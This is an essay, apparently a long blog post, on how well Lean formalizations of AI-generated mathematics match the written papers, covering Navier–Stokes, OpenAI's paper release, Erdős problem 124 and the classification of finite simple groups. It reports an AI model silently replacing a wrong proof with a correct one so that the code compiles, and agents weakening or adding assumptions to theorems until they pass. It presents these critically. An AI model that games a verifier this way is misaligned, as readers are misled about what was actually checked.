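The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. The official problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them is enough. A and B are versions of the claim that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D are versions of the claim that it can break down under a smooth outside force. C is set in infinite space and D in a space that repeats in every direction.

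On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The main theorem, in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region of space and time, that makes the top speed of a fluid initially at rest go to infinity as time approaches 1. The fluid's total energy stays bounded.

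The agents chose the flow first, then defined the force as whatever makes the equations hold, which is possible for any flow. The hard part is keeping that force smooth when the velocity becomes infinite. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster, with small pulses around it that cancel the part of the force that would otherwise blow up.

The paper has 166 pages, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* compares this with Barendregt and Wiedijk's old estimate that formalizing a textbook page takes a working week. If a research page takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 person-hours, so the post describes the cost as falling by four orders of magnitude. But the 17 hours are elapsed time, not computing cost. A commenter put that cost at $1 million to $2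 million, without giving a source, and estimated that having people do the work would have cost about ten times as much.

CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a copy of the introduction to OpenAI's code, describes two Lean theorems about the Navier–Stokes equations. The first is that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. The second is the corresponding claim for a repeating space. These are statements C and D of the prize problem, so they settle the prize question. As CodeKK's copy describes them, the Lean theorems omit some of what the paper's theorem adds, such as the fluid starting from rest.

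To check that OpenAI's formal statement expresses C, readers can compare it with Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which states all four alternatives in Lean and explains the choices involved. For example, the problem begins at time 0, so the rate of change at that moment has to be one-sided.

Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. That confidence is justified for C and D. But OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented" in the paper, which a reader could easily take to include every lemma in its 166 pages. The paper may also get less care than it once would have. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) points out that people now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a clear explanation of it.

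### A wrong proof that became a right one

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn against trusting a paper because of its Lean code. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization, which means using an AI system to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. In the first, the formal statement is already correct and the AI has to turn a written proof into something Lean accepts. In the second, the AI has to translate the whole text faithfully, including each definition, lemma and argument. Success at the first task doesn't show that the AI has succeeded at the second.

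They illustrate this with a claim from school algebra:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

Their deliberately wrong proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², claiming a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, and concludes that it is nonnegative because both factors are. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. Even if the factorization were right, the argument would fail because x − 1 is negative when x is below 1.

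Bastounis and colleagues gave this proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument in Lean so that it compiled. The model swapped the multiplicities of the roots and returned a correct proof. A Lean proof along those lines can be as short as this:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
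  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The third line gives the correct factorization, and the tactic `ring` proves it by multiplying out. The last line uses the facts that a square is never negative and that x + 1 is not negative here. With the wrong factorization in the third line, `ring` would fail, so a faithful translation would not have compiled. The model could satisfy the request only by departing from the text.

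A Lean file that compiles shows only that the inequality is true, though someone who saw it next to the written proof might conclude that the written proof was right too.

The model can also replace a correct argument with a different one. In another example, the written proof shows that the square of a symmetric matrix has a nonnegative trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) by changing coordinates to make the matrix diagonal. The model instead showed directly that the trace is a sum of squares. Its proof is arguably better, but it doesn't check the change of coordinates in the written proof.

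### Four derivatives or five

The same thing happened in the Navier–Stokes paper. Lemma 8.6 starts with a smooth function F that has average zero on a square whose opposite edges are joined, so that F repeats in both directions. The lemma concerns the function φ, also with average zero, whose rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. The paper bounds φ and its first m derivatives in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the nearest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5.

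To see where these numbers come from, write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and let |k| be the length of k. Up to constant factors:

- Taking m derivatives multiplies the size of a wave by at most |k|ᵐ.
- Undoing N divides the wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This can be small, but never much smaller than 1/|k|, so the wave grows by a factor of at most |k|.
- If the first s derivatives of F are bounded, the wave has size at most 1/|k|ˢ to begin with.

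Each wave therefore has size at most |k|^(m + 1 − s). About r of the waves have |k| close to r, so the sizes of all the waves add up to at most the sum of r^(m + 2 − s) over r = 1, 2, 3, … This sum is infinite when s = m + 3, because its terms are 1/r, but finite when s = m + 4, because its terms are 1/r², so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof needs a fifth because it uses a cruder estimate, in which the waves shrink like 1/|k|⁴ instead of 1/|k|³.

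This calculation supports the paper's bound, so the mismatch does not suggest an error in the paper. The theorem is also unaffected, because F is smooth and therefore has the five derivatives the Lean proof uses. Only someone who wants to reuse the sharper bound has to rely on the written argument.

The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must be equal. Let w be the difference between their velocities. To show that w is zero, both versions look at a large ball of radius about R and bound the effect of the pressure near its edge. With B for a measure of the size of w in the ball, A for the size of its gradient and C for a constant, the bounds are:

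```
Paper:  (C/R) · [ (B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4) ]
Lean:   C · [ (B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4) ]
```

The last terms agree once the factor 1/R is multiplied in, but the first terms do not. The paper cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps to recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operation. This requires an extra derivative, which is why A appears. However, the Lean bound holds at every moment, rather than at almost every moment as in the paper.

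Someone who mainly wants to finish a formal proof would make choices like these, and people have made them too, including the Flyspeck team. The two mismatches show that the Lean code doesn't always follow the paper line by line, but they don't show how often it differs.

Bastounis and colleagues grant that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. The Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the paper's argument is flawed. However, their abstract suggests that the process may offer "no confidence" in the written argument, which seems too strong. A wrong argument often leads to a false conclusion, so learning that the conclusion is true is some evidence for the argument, though far from a guarantee.

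### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also have a theorem, which they summarize by saying that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem. Their example is an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

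This identity holds for every number, but r may not exist. If p is x₁² + x₂² − n, then n is the smallest number that is not a sum of two squares, which is 3, so r = 1/4. But if p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then p = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no such n exists and r is undefined. A careless translation into Lean hides this problem because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean then takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the identity.

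Bastounis and colleagues define a faithful translator as one that translates the passage when r exists and refuses when it does not. No algorithm can always tell whether r exists. The reason goes back to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Later work showed that polynomial equations can encode the same question, and that nine unknowns are enough. For any program, there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution exactly when the program runs forever on input n. For this p, the number r exists if the program runs forever on at least one input.

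Suppose we had a device that solved the halting problem. We could use it to check inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until we found one on which the program runs forever. But if the program stops on every input, this search never ends. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the device works in every case either, and in this sense the problem is harder than the halting problem.

They then add alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n. Each added layer gives a harder problem, which remains unsolvable even with a device that answers every question one level down. A translator that handles all such texts would have to solve problems at every level. "Harder than any computational problem" therefore means harder than any problem at a fixed level.

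The theorem applies only to a translator that must give a verdict on every text in an infinite family, never be wrong, and never answer "I can't tell". It does not apply to one that can report a missing step. Lean has another way to define the smallest n, which requires the author to prove that a suitable n exists. A translator that used it would find no such proof in the textbook and could report the gap, as a good referee would.

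A worst-case result also shows very little about any particular text. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving whether r exists for a single polynomial. Similarly, no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, yet AI systems have proved some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. The two mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found by reading the code are much better evidence about the Navier–Stokes paper than their theorem is.

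They also describe a case where an attempt at faithful translation failed badly. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy went through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful, and Lean accepted the code despite the mistakes.

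### 722 papers, 372 problems and 290 theorems

On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Reports of the release give very different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems OpenAI gave the model |
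| 722 | Papers |
| 372 | Problems on which OpenAI reports results |
| About 234 | Problems OpenAI considers fully solved |
| About 325 | Papers with some Lean code |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code |
| About 252 | Theorems whose Lean code states the paper's main result |

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups, or about two papers per problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) counts each group as one result that resolves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. The figure of 234 fully solved problems, 63% of the total, comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which also reports that special cases were solved in another 27%.

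The last three rows are based on figures in Xena, which reports that about 45% of the papers have some Lean code. Leech and colleagues wrote a month earlier that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. If they meant 42% of the papers, that is about 303, which is close to the other counts. The remaining difference could come from later additions or from counting papers instead of theorems. If they meant 42% of the problems, the number is only about 156.

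Whether a formalization is complete matters more than these differences. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. According to Xena, some formalizations seem to have been unfinished on the release date, and OpenAI published what it had.

Paper 194, for example, contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, produced by OpenAI's model. The conjecture has been open since 1960 and concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how irregular a geometric object is at a point. On a curve, it is 1 at a smooth point and 2 where the curve crosses itself. Algebraists describe the object near a point by a structure called a local ring. Lech conjectured that the multiplicity never goes down when one local ring is extended to another in a well-behaved way that algebraists call flat. The paper's main theorem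 covers every dimension and doesn't restrict the type of numbers involved.

The paper comes with a Lean file, but the main theorem in that file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. If the file compiles, and comparator and several kernels accept it, the reader knows that Corollary 5.4 is true, which is impressive in itself according to Xena. The reader still does not know that Lech's conjecture is true, because only the text supports the rest of its proof. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the paper to notice this, which is the first of Buzzard's four questions.

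There are probably other such cases. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, also stops short of the main result. The mismatch is milder in OpenAI's December papers on four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one space has the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The Lean proof doesn't establish the broader claims in the six accompanying manuscripts, including the claim that infinitely many such spaces exist.

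Other papers in the October release match their code well. One 199-page paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since superseded. Leech and colleagues note that the paper's formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mismatch.

By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. None of the three papers had Lean code, which is weak evidence that formalization catches errors. More than half of all the papers had no code, and Xena attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error, so they may amount to a single mistake.

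### Checking the theorem, the argument and the match

A reader of a paper with Lean code may want to check whether the theorem is true, whether the written argument is right, or whether the code follows the paper. These checks differ greatly in how well they meet each of the three senses of "easy to check".

| Job | Cost | Capability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the theorem | Low, if the formal statement is short | Anyone who can read the statement can run the checkers | High with up-to-date checkers, if the statement is right |
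| Check the written argument | Weeks or years of expert reading | Needs an expert, though not one who could have found the proof | Moderate, since referees miss errors |
| Check that they match | Requires reading both the paper and the code | Needs someone who knows both Lean and the field | Nobody has measured it |

Lean code helps a referee by showing that the conclusion is true, which lets them concentrate on the steps. But the help is limited, because one of the best ways to expose a bad proof is to find a counterexample to its conclusion, and a true theorem has none. The referee of the cubic inequality could test any number of values of x without noticing an error, and would have to check the factorization itself.

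AI may make it faster to check that code matches a paper. Bastounis and colleagues found careful comparison "highly time consuming", but when they asked ChatGPT about the two passages, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. They had made the task easier by naming the passage and saying they suspected a mistranslation. Meta's experience suggests that AI judges do worse when nobody tells them where to look. To test this properly, researchers could plant known mismatches in a long formalization and count how many the judge finds and how many false ones it reports.

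A hostile producer has little to gain from a mismatch between paper and code if readers want only the theorem, but a mismatch could harm readers who use the rest of the paper. A producer could attach a valid Lean proof to a paper with a false lemma, and readers who thought the Lean proof covered the whole paper might build on that lemma. Bastounis and colleagues add that such papers could also mislead future AI systems trained on them.

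Even if the paper were written from the finished Lean proof, somebody would still have to check that the prose matches the code. A more modest remedy is to name, next to each lemma, the Lean theorem that proves it. Readers could then compare the two statements and rely on the kernel to check the proofs. For Lemma 8.6, they would have seen a 4 in one statement and a 5 in the other. This would not check the paper's own argument for a lemma, but anyone citing the lemma would know exactly which version Lean had accepted.

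## Statements that rest on thousands of lines of definitions

Printing the Lean version of a lemma next to the written one helps only readers who can understand the Lean version. Readers can usually understand a statement about whole numbers at a glance, but they can miss mistakes. Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem on Xena looks right but is false, because it lets a, b and c be 0. That mistake does little harm, since no sound kernel will accept a proof of a false statement.

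A slip that weakens the statement is worse. Suppose an author defines `FermatsLastTheorem` as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c, but writes `n = 3` where the condition should be `n ≥ 3`. Mathematicians proved that case in the eighteenth century, so the statement is true and the kernel will accept a proof of it. A reader who trusts the name `FermatsLastTheorem` will think the author has proved the full theorem.

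A wrong statement can be too strong, in which case it is often false and nobody can prove it. It can also be too weak, which makes it easier to prove than it should be, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it.

### Erdős problem 124

Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project states many of these in Lean, mostly without proofs. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Alexeev describes giving several of the open ones to Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, one night in November 2025. By morning Aristotle had proved problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections from 1997.

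The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers d, called bases, that are each at least 3 and whose fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. For example, 20 = 16 + 3 + 1.

In that example, 1 counts as a power, because 3⁰ = 1. If 1 is allowed, the problem is easy:

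1. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, with a 1 for each base, and let x be any power on the list.
2. The powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding this up over all the bases, and using the condition on the fractions, shows that the powers smaller than x add up to at least x − 1.
4. So if sums of the earlier powers reach every number up to their total, then including x extends the range without leaving a gap. Starting from 1, the sums reach every number.

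The harder version leaves out the 1s. With r bases, the total in step 3 is then only guaranteed to be at least x − 1 − r, so gaps can appear and the argument fails. This version also needs the bases to have no common divisor greater than 1. If all the bases were even, for example, sums of their powers would always be even.

On the morning of November 30, Buzzard asked on Lean's forum for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy" (Zulip Chat Archive, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025). Bloom replied two and a half hours later that Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Its solution did not appear to help with the harder one, which comes from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three colleagues. Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997.

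The Lean file was not at fault. Alexeev believed it faithfully stated the problem on Bloom's website, but the website had taken its wording from Erdős, who probably meant something else. According to Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, nobody had noticed that Erdős left out a key hypothesis until Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem. The suspiciously short proof prompted people to look, and someone who knew the original papers could explain what had happened. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now states the two versions as separate theorems and marks only the easier one as solved with Aristotle.

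### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Everyone who discussed problem 124 could understand both versions. But in 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked for a formal proof of a theorem that few mathematicians could state. According to slides by Lean's developers, Scholze said he had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had "some small lingering doubts". Johan Commelin led the team that formalized it in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which finished in 2022. The proof needed only minor corrections, and according to the slides the team verified and simplified it without fully understanding it.

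They could not treat the statement in the same way. In ordinary notation, for numbers 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, it is:

Extⁱ(ℳ_p′(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Here S is a kind of space built up from finite sets, ℳ_p′(S) is a space of measures on S, and V is a vector space with an unusual notion of length. Extⁱ is a series of groups describing how two objects can combine into larger ones. The theorem uses these groups as defined in condensed mathematics, a framework that Scholze and Dustin Clausen developed as a replacement for ordinary topology. Each of these terms depends on further definitions, many of which Mathlib lacked, so the team had to write them.

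The team, which included Adam Topaz, added a folder of examples as evidence that its definitions were right. The examples are proofs of facts that should hold if the definitions mean what their names suggest. One simple example is that Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ) has exactly two elements. These correspond to the two ways to build a commutative group that contains a copy of the integers and leaves a two-element group when that copy is collapsed to a point. One way is to form all pairs of an integer and an element of the two-element group. The other is to take the integers themselves, with the even numbers as the copy. If a faulty definition made every Ext group zero, Scholze's theorem would be trivial, and this example would expose the fault.

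Examples are much easier to judge than a definition, though they cannot prove that the definition is right. Someone who knows what Ext should do can read a short list of facts about it without following how the team constructed it in Lean.

### The list of finite simple groups

On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give a third and each has an inverse, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups do not break down into smaller groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues,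 in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations.

The classification of finite simple groups can be stated in one sentence: every finite simple group is cyclic of prime order, an alternating group on at least five symbols, a member of one of 16 infinite families of Lie type, or one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. But the formal statement has to define everything on this list. According to Xena, the file that contains it imports more than 250,000 lines, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions.

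These definitions are hard to judge by eye. One way to define a group is to give a few generators and the equations they satisfy, which mathematicians call a presentation. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, defined most of the sporadic groups this way in an earlier Lean statement that left out the proofs. For a small example, take two generators a and b with

a² = b³ = (ab)⁵ = 1.

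This presentation defines the group of 60 rotations of a dodecahedron, which is simple. Changing the 5 to a 4 gives the group of 24 rotations of a cube, which is not simple, and changing it to a 7 gives an infinite group. A reader cannot tell from the line alone which number is right. Presentations of sporadic groups are usually much longer, and few people know these groups well.

Stating the four color theorem takes about 140 lines of definitions, which a suitable reader can read in an afternoon. At that speed, one person would need 40 afternoons, or eight working weeks, to read 5,600 lines. Axiom's agents wrote the entire proof in 24 days. The comparison is rough, because several readers could share the work and the agents used far more computing. But it shows that reading the statement can become a large part of checking a proof.

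Commelin foresaw the issue in November 2024, writing that even if AI does the proofs, "we still want to do the statement by hand" (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). Axiom's statement instead comes from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups.

### What a proof shows about its own statement

Buzzard then remarks that the proof in Axiom's code is by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. He is partly right, though the argument sounds circular.

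Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, contained a typo and described some other group. The real Monster is a finite simple group but would match nothing on the list, so the formal statement would be false and a sound kernel would reject every proof of it. The same is true of the other 25 sporadic groups and every member of the infinite families. A successful proof shows that the list is complete, provided that Lean's definition of "finite simple group" is right. That definition is short enough for people to check by reading it.

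A proof doesn't show that the list contains nothing extra. If the entry for the Monster also covered a thousand other groups, the statement would still be true but weaker, and if it covered every simple group, the statement would be trivial. A definition that looks reasonable can make an entry too broad. In the same 2024 discussion, Carneiro complained about proposals to define a sporadic group as "the group which is simple and has order <big number>", calling them technically true but not helpful. The number of elements does not always determine a simple group. Two different simple groups have 20,160 elements, and an entry defined by that number would cover both.

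The proof gives some indirect evidence that the statement isn't trivial. Axiom's agents followed the published argument closely enough to find 34 noteworthy problems with it, the most substantial concerning the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They would hardly have needed to resolve these if the statement had an easy proof. But a single loose entry would simplify only the part of the proof about that entry's group, and nobody is likely to notice this in 43.1 million lines.

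To rule out extra groups, someone can prove that each sporadic entry describes exactly one group, that the group is simple, and that its size matches the standard tables. Working separately from Axiom, Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, built 15 of the 26 sporadic groups from codes, lattices and other structures, and proved their sizes and that they are simple. He does not try to prove that the list of simple groups is complete. If someone proved that these 15 groups are the same as the ones in Tau Ceti, readers would no longer have to judge those definitions by eye. They would still have to check the other 11, which include the Monster.

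### The Hodge conjecture

The Hodge conjecture, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, is roughly that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations all come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. Mathlib does not yet define the cycle class map, which matches the smaller shapes with the features they produce. When Buzzard wrote in November, a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

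That is nearly twice as many lines as the definitions for the classification take up, and the statement has no proof, so it may not even be true. If the statement is too strong, someone may find a counterexample that doesn't apply to the real conjecture. If it is too weak, an AI system could prove it and appear to have solved the real problem, as with Erdős problem 124. Proving the known cases of the conjecture is a useful precaution. If a known case is false in Lean, or true for a trivial reason, some definition is wrong.

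At least mathematicians agree on what the Hodge conjecture is. With quantum Yang–Mills theory they also had to choose which concept to formalize.

### Testing a definition of "prime"

A deliberately bad definition shows what each way of testing a definition can find. People often describe a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself. Taken literally, for positive whole numbers, that gives:

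n is prime if every divisor of n is 1 or n.

This counts 1 as prime, which mathematicians do not.

The easiest test is to try known cases. The definition gives the right answer for 2, 7 and 12 but the wrong one for 1. Someone who tries only ordinary numbers will miss the mistake, so extreme cases such as 0, 1 and the empty set are the most useful to test.

A more thorough test of a definition is to prove the facts that make the concept useful. For example, every whole number above 1 should have only one factorization into primes, apart from the order of the factors. If the definition of a prime mistakenly included 1, nobody could prove this fact, because 6 would be both 2 · 3 and 1 · 2 · 3. Mathlib's lemmas about `riemannZeta` are the best possible result of such a test, because only one function satisfies them.

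Two people can also write definitions independently and then try to prove them equivalent. If the second person writes "n has exactly two divisors", the proof fails at n = 1 and exposes the mistake. But the second person might write "whenever n divides a · b, it divides a or b". For positive numbers, this is equivalent to the bad definition and also counts 1 as prime, so the proof succeeds even though both definitions are wrong. As with two kernels, how reliable the test is depends on how independent the two people are.

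Another test is to try to prove the negation of the theorem. If the definition of a prime mistakenly includes 1, the claim that the square root of every prime is irrational is false, because √1 = 1, and an automatic prover will find this counterexample almost at once. Alexeev found several real mistakes this way. The Lean version of Erdős problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where its author meant n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on this mistake. For problem 56, two mathematicians had published a counterexample in 1994 with a parameter of 212. Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters as small as 2, which revealed that the written problem had left a hypothesis unstated.

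Searching for counterexamples does not find statements that are too weak. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Counting 1 as prime makes the claim easier to satisfy, so a search is even less likely to find a counterexample. A prover can, however, look for one kind of weak statement, a theorem that is true but empty because its hypotheses contradict each other. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checkers for empty statements and for counterexamples, but notes that finding many defects still takes an understanding of meaning that such tools lack.

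In back-translation, an AI model that has not seen the original text describes the formal version in ordinary words, and a person compares that description with the original. This would catch an error such as "some divisor" in place of "every divisor". But for the bad definition of prime, the model might well answer "a number divisible only by 1 and itself", which would match the original perfectly. Back-translation only checks the code against the original text, so it can't help when that text is wrong, as it was for problem 124.

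Using definitions also tests them, because a wrong one sooner or later gets in the way of a proof. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, worry that people will spend millions of dollars on AI-written libraries that nobody uses. Their example is Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. After a company produced an AI-written formalization, the team already working on the 8-dimensional case found it easier to throw the code away than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues object mainly that unused code adds nothing to understanding, but its definitions also miss the testing that comes with use.

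### How often AI systems get statements wrong

Some published figures measure only whether Lean can parse a statement. *Safe* (2025) reports as "accuracy" that 30,809 of 43,652 steps of mathematical reasoning became valid Lean statements. The researchers used a small AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to check separately whether the statements meant the same as the original steps.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference in *Beyond Compilation*. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks and had eight AI systems write them in Lean without proofs. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

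A GPT-5.2 agent that could search Mathlib and see the compiler's error messages had the most translations accepted. Of its 198 statements that compiled, the judges accepted 131. Three human reviewers, working blind, checked the other 67 and by majority found 54 wrong. An expert checked 70 of the accepted translations and found three wrong. If that rate holds for all the accepted translations, about 60 of the 198 statements that compiled, or 30%, differed in meaning from the textbook.

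One of these mistakes concerns a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses. The textbook claims that such a set must contain the identity matrix, and assumes that the matrices are invertible. Mathlib gives every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the Lean version's conditions without containing the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In a set of 69 rejected translations, any two reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time, and in two cases Lean confirmed an error that most of the reviewers had missed. Even for textbook mathematics, checking a formal statement by reading it is much less reliable than checking a proof with a kernel.

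When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the compiler's error messages and no other tool, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203. The judges accepted 127 of these, up from 45, but rejected 76, up from 9. A system that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it sometimes gets it to compile by changing its meaning.

Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote statements that compiled about 95% of the time. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of them, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classed only four as real errors. This doesn't give an overall error rate, because nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted. When Zhang and colleagues tested the review against human labels, it missed about one error in six. Opus also reviewed some statements it had written.

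The models may also have seen the textbooks in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) describes a test that could help detect this. Researchers change one number in a problem and check whether the formal version includes the change or reverts to the original. If it reverts, the model is recalling a familiar problem instead of translating the one it was given.

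The high share of false alarms is to be expected when a judge stays the same while the systems it judges improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones.

| Bad translations per 1,000 | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Share of rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

With the better system, a person who checks the judge's rejections spends most of the time on correct translations. Proofs of equivalence can settle some of these cases. For nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proofs showed that the two statements were equivalent, so at least one grade in each pair was wrong. But a failed attempt at such a proof reveals little. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used an automatic search that proved equivalence for only 113 of 183 pairs of accepted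 translations.

These were all single statements that used definitions already in Mathlib. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, had AI agents formalize 20 whole research papers on mathematical optimization, including any new definitions and the proofs. All 20 projects compiled without a `sorry`. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers, with two experts on each paper, and judged 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. (The counts for the individual papers add up to 473 of 497.)

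An AI checker had passed the mistakes too. One was in the Lean version of a remark that a moving point converges to a limit if a certain function has the Kadec–Klee property. The Lean theorem assumed that the function has this property and concluded the same thing, so its whole proof was `id`, the function that returns its input. The agents could also add assumptions to a theorem after repeatedly failing to prove it, if they judged that the original had omitted them. Sometimes that is right, but it also lets the agents turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

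An error rate of about 4% per definition matters because a theorem can depend on many definitions. If each of 50 definitions had an independent 4.3% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 89%. The errors that Bai and colleagues found were clustered in seven papers. The other 13 had none, whereas independent errors would have left only about seven papers without any. The risk for a typical set of 50 definitions is therefore lower than 89%, but still much higher than 4.3%. Proving a theorem that uses the definitions will expose some of the wrong ones, though not those that only make the theorem weaker.

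## Quantum Yang-Mills theory and the choice of what to prove

Physicists have used quantum Yang–Mills theory for half a century without an agreed definition, so a proposed definition can't be checked against a standard one, as a definition of a prime number can. In *Yang–Mills for mathematicians*, Chatterjee remarks that physicists make surprisingly accurate predictions with quantum field theories "without really understanding what these objects are". On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. A computer could confirm the Lean proof, but five experts had to work out whether it proved the right theorem.

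### Clocks that turn in several ways

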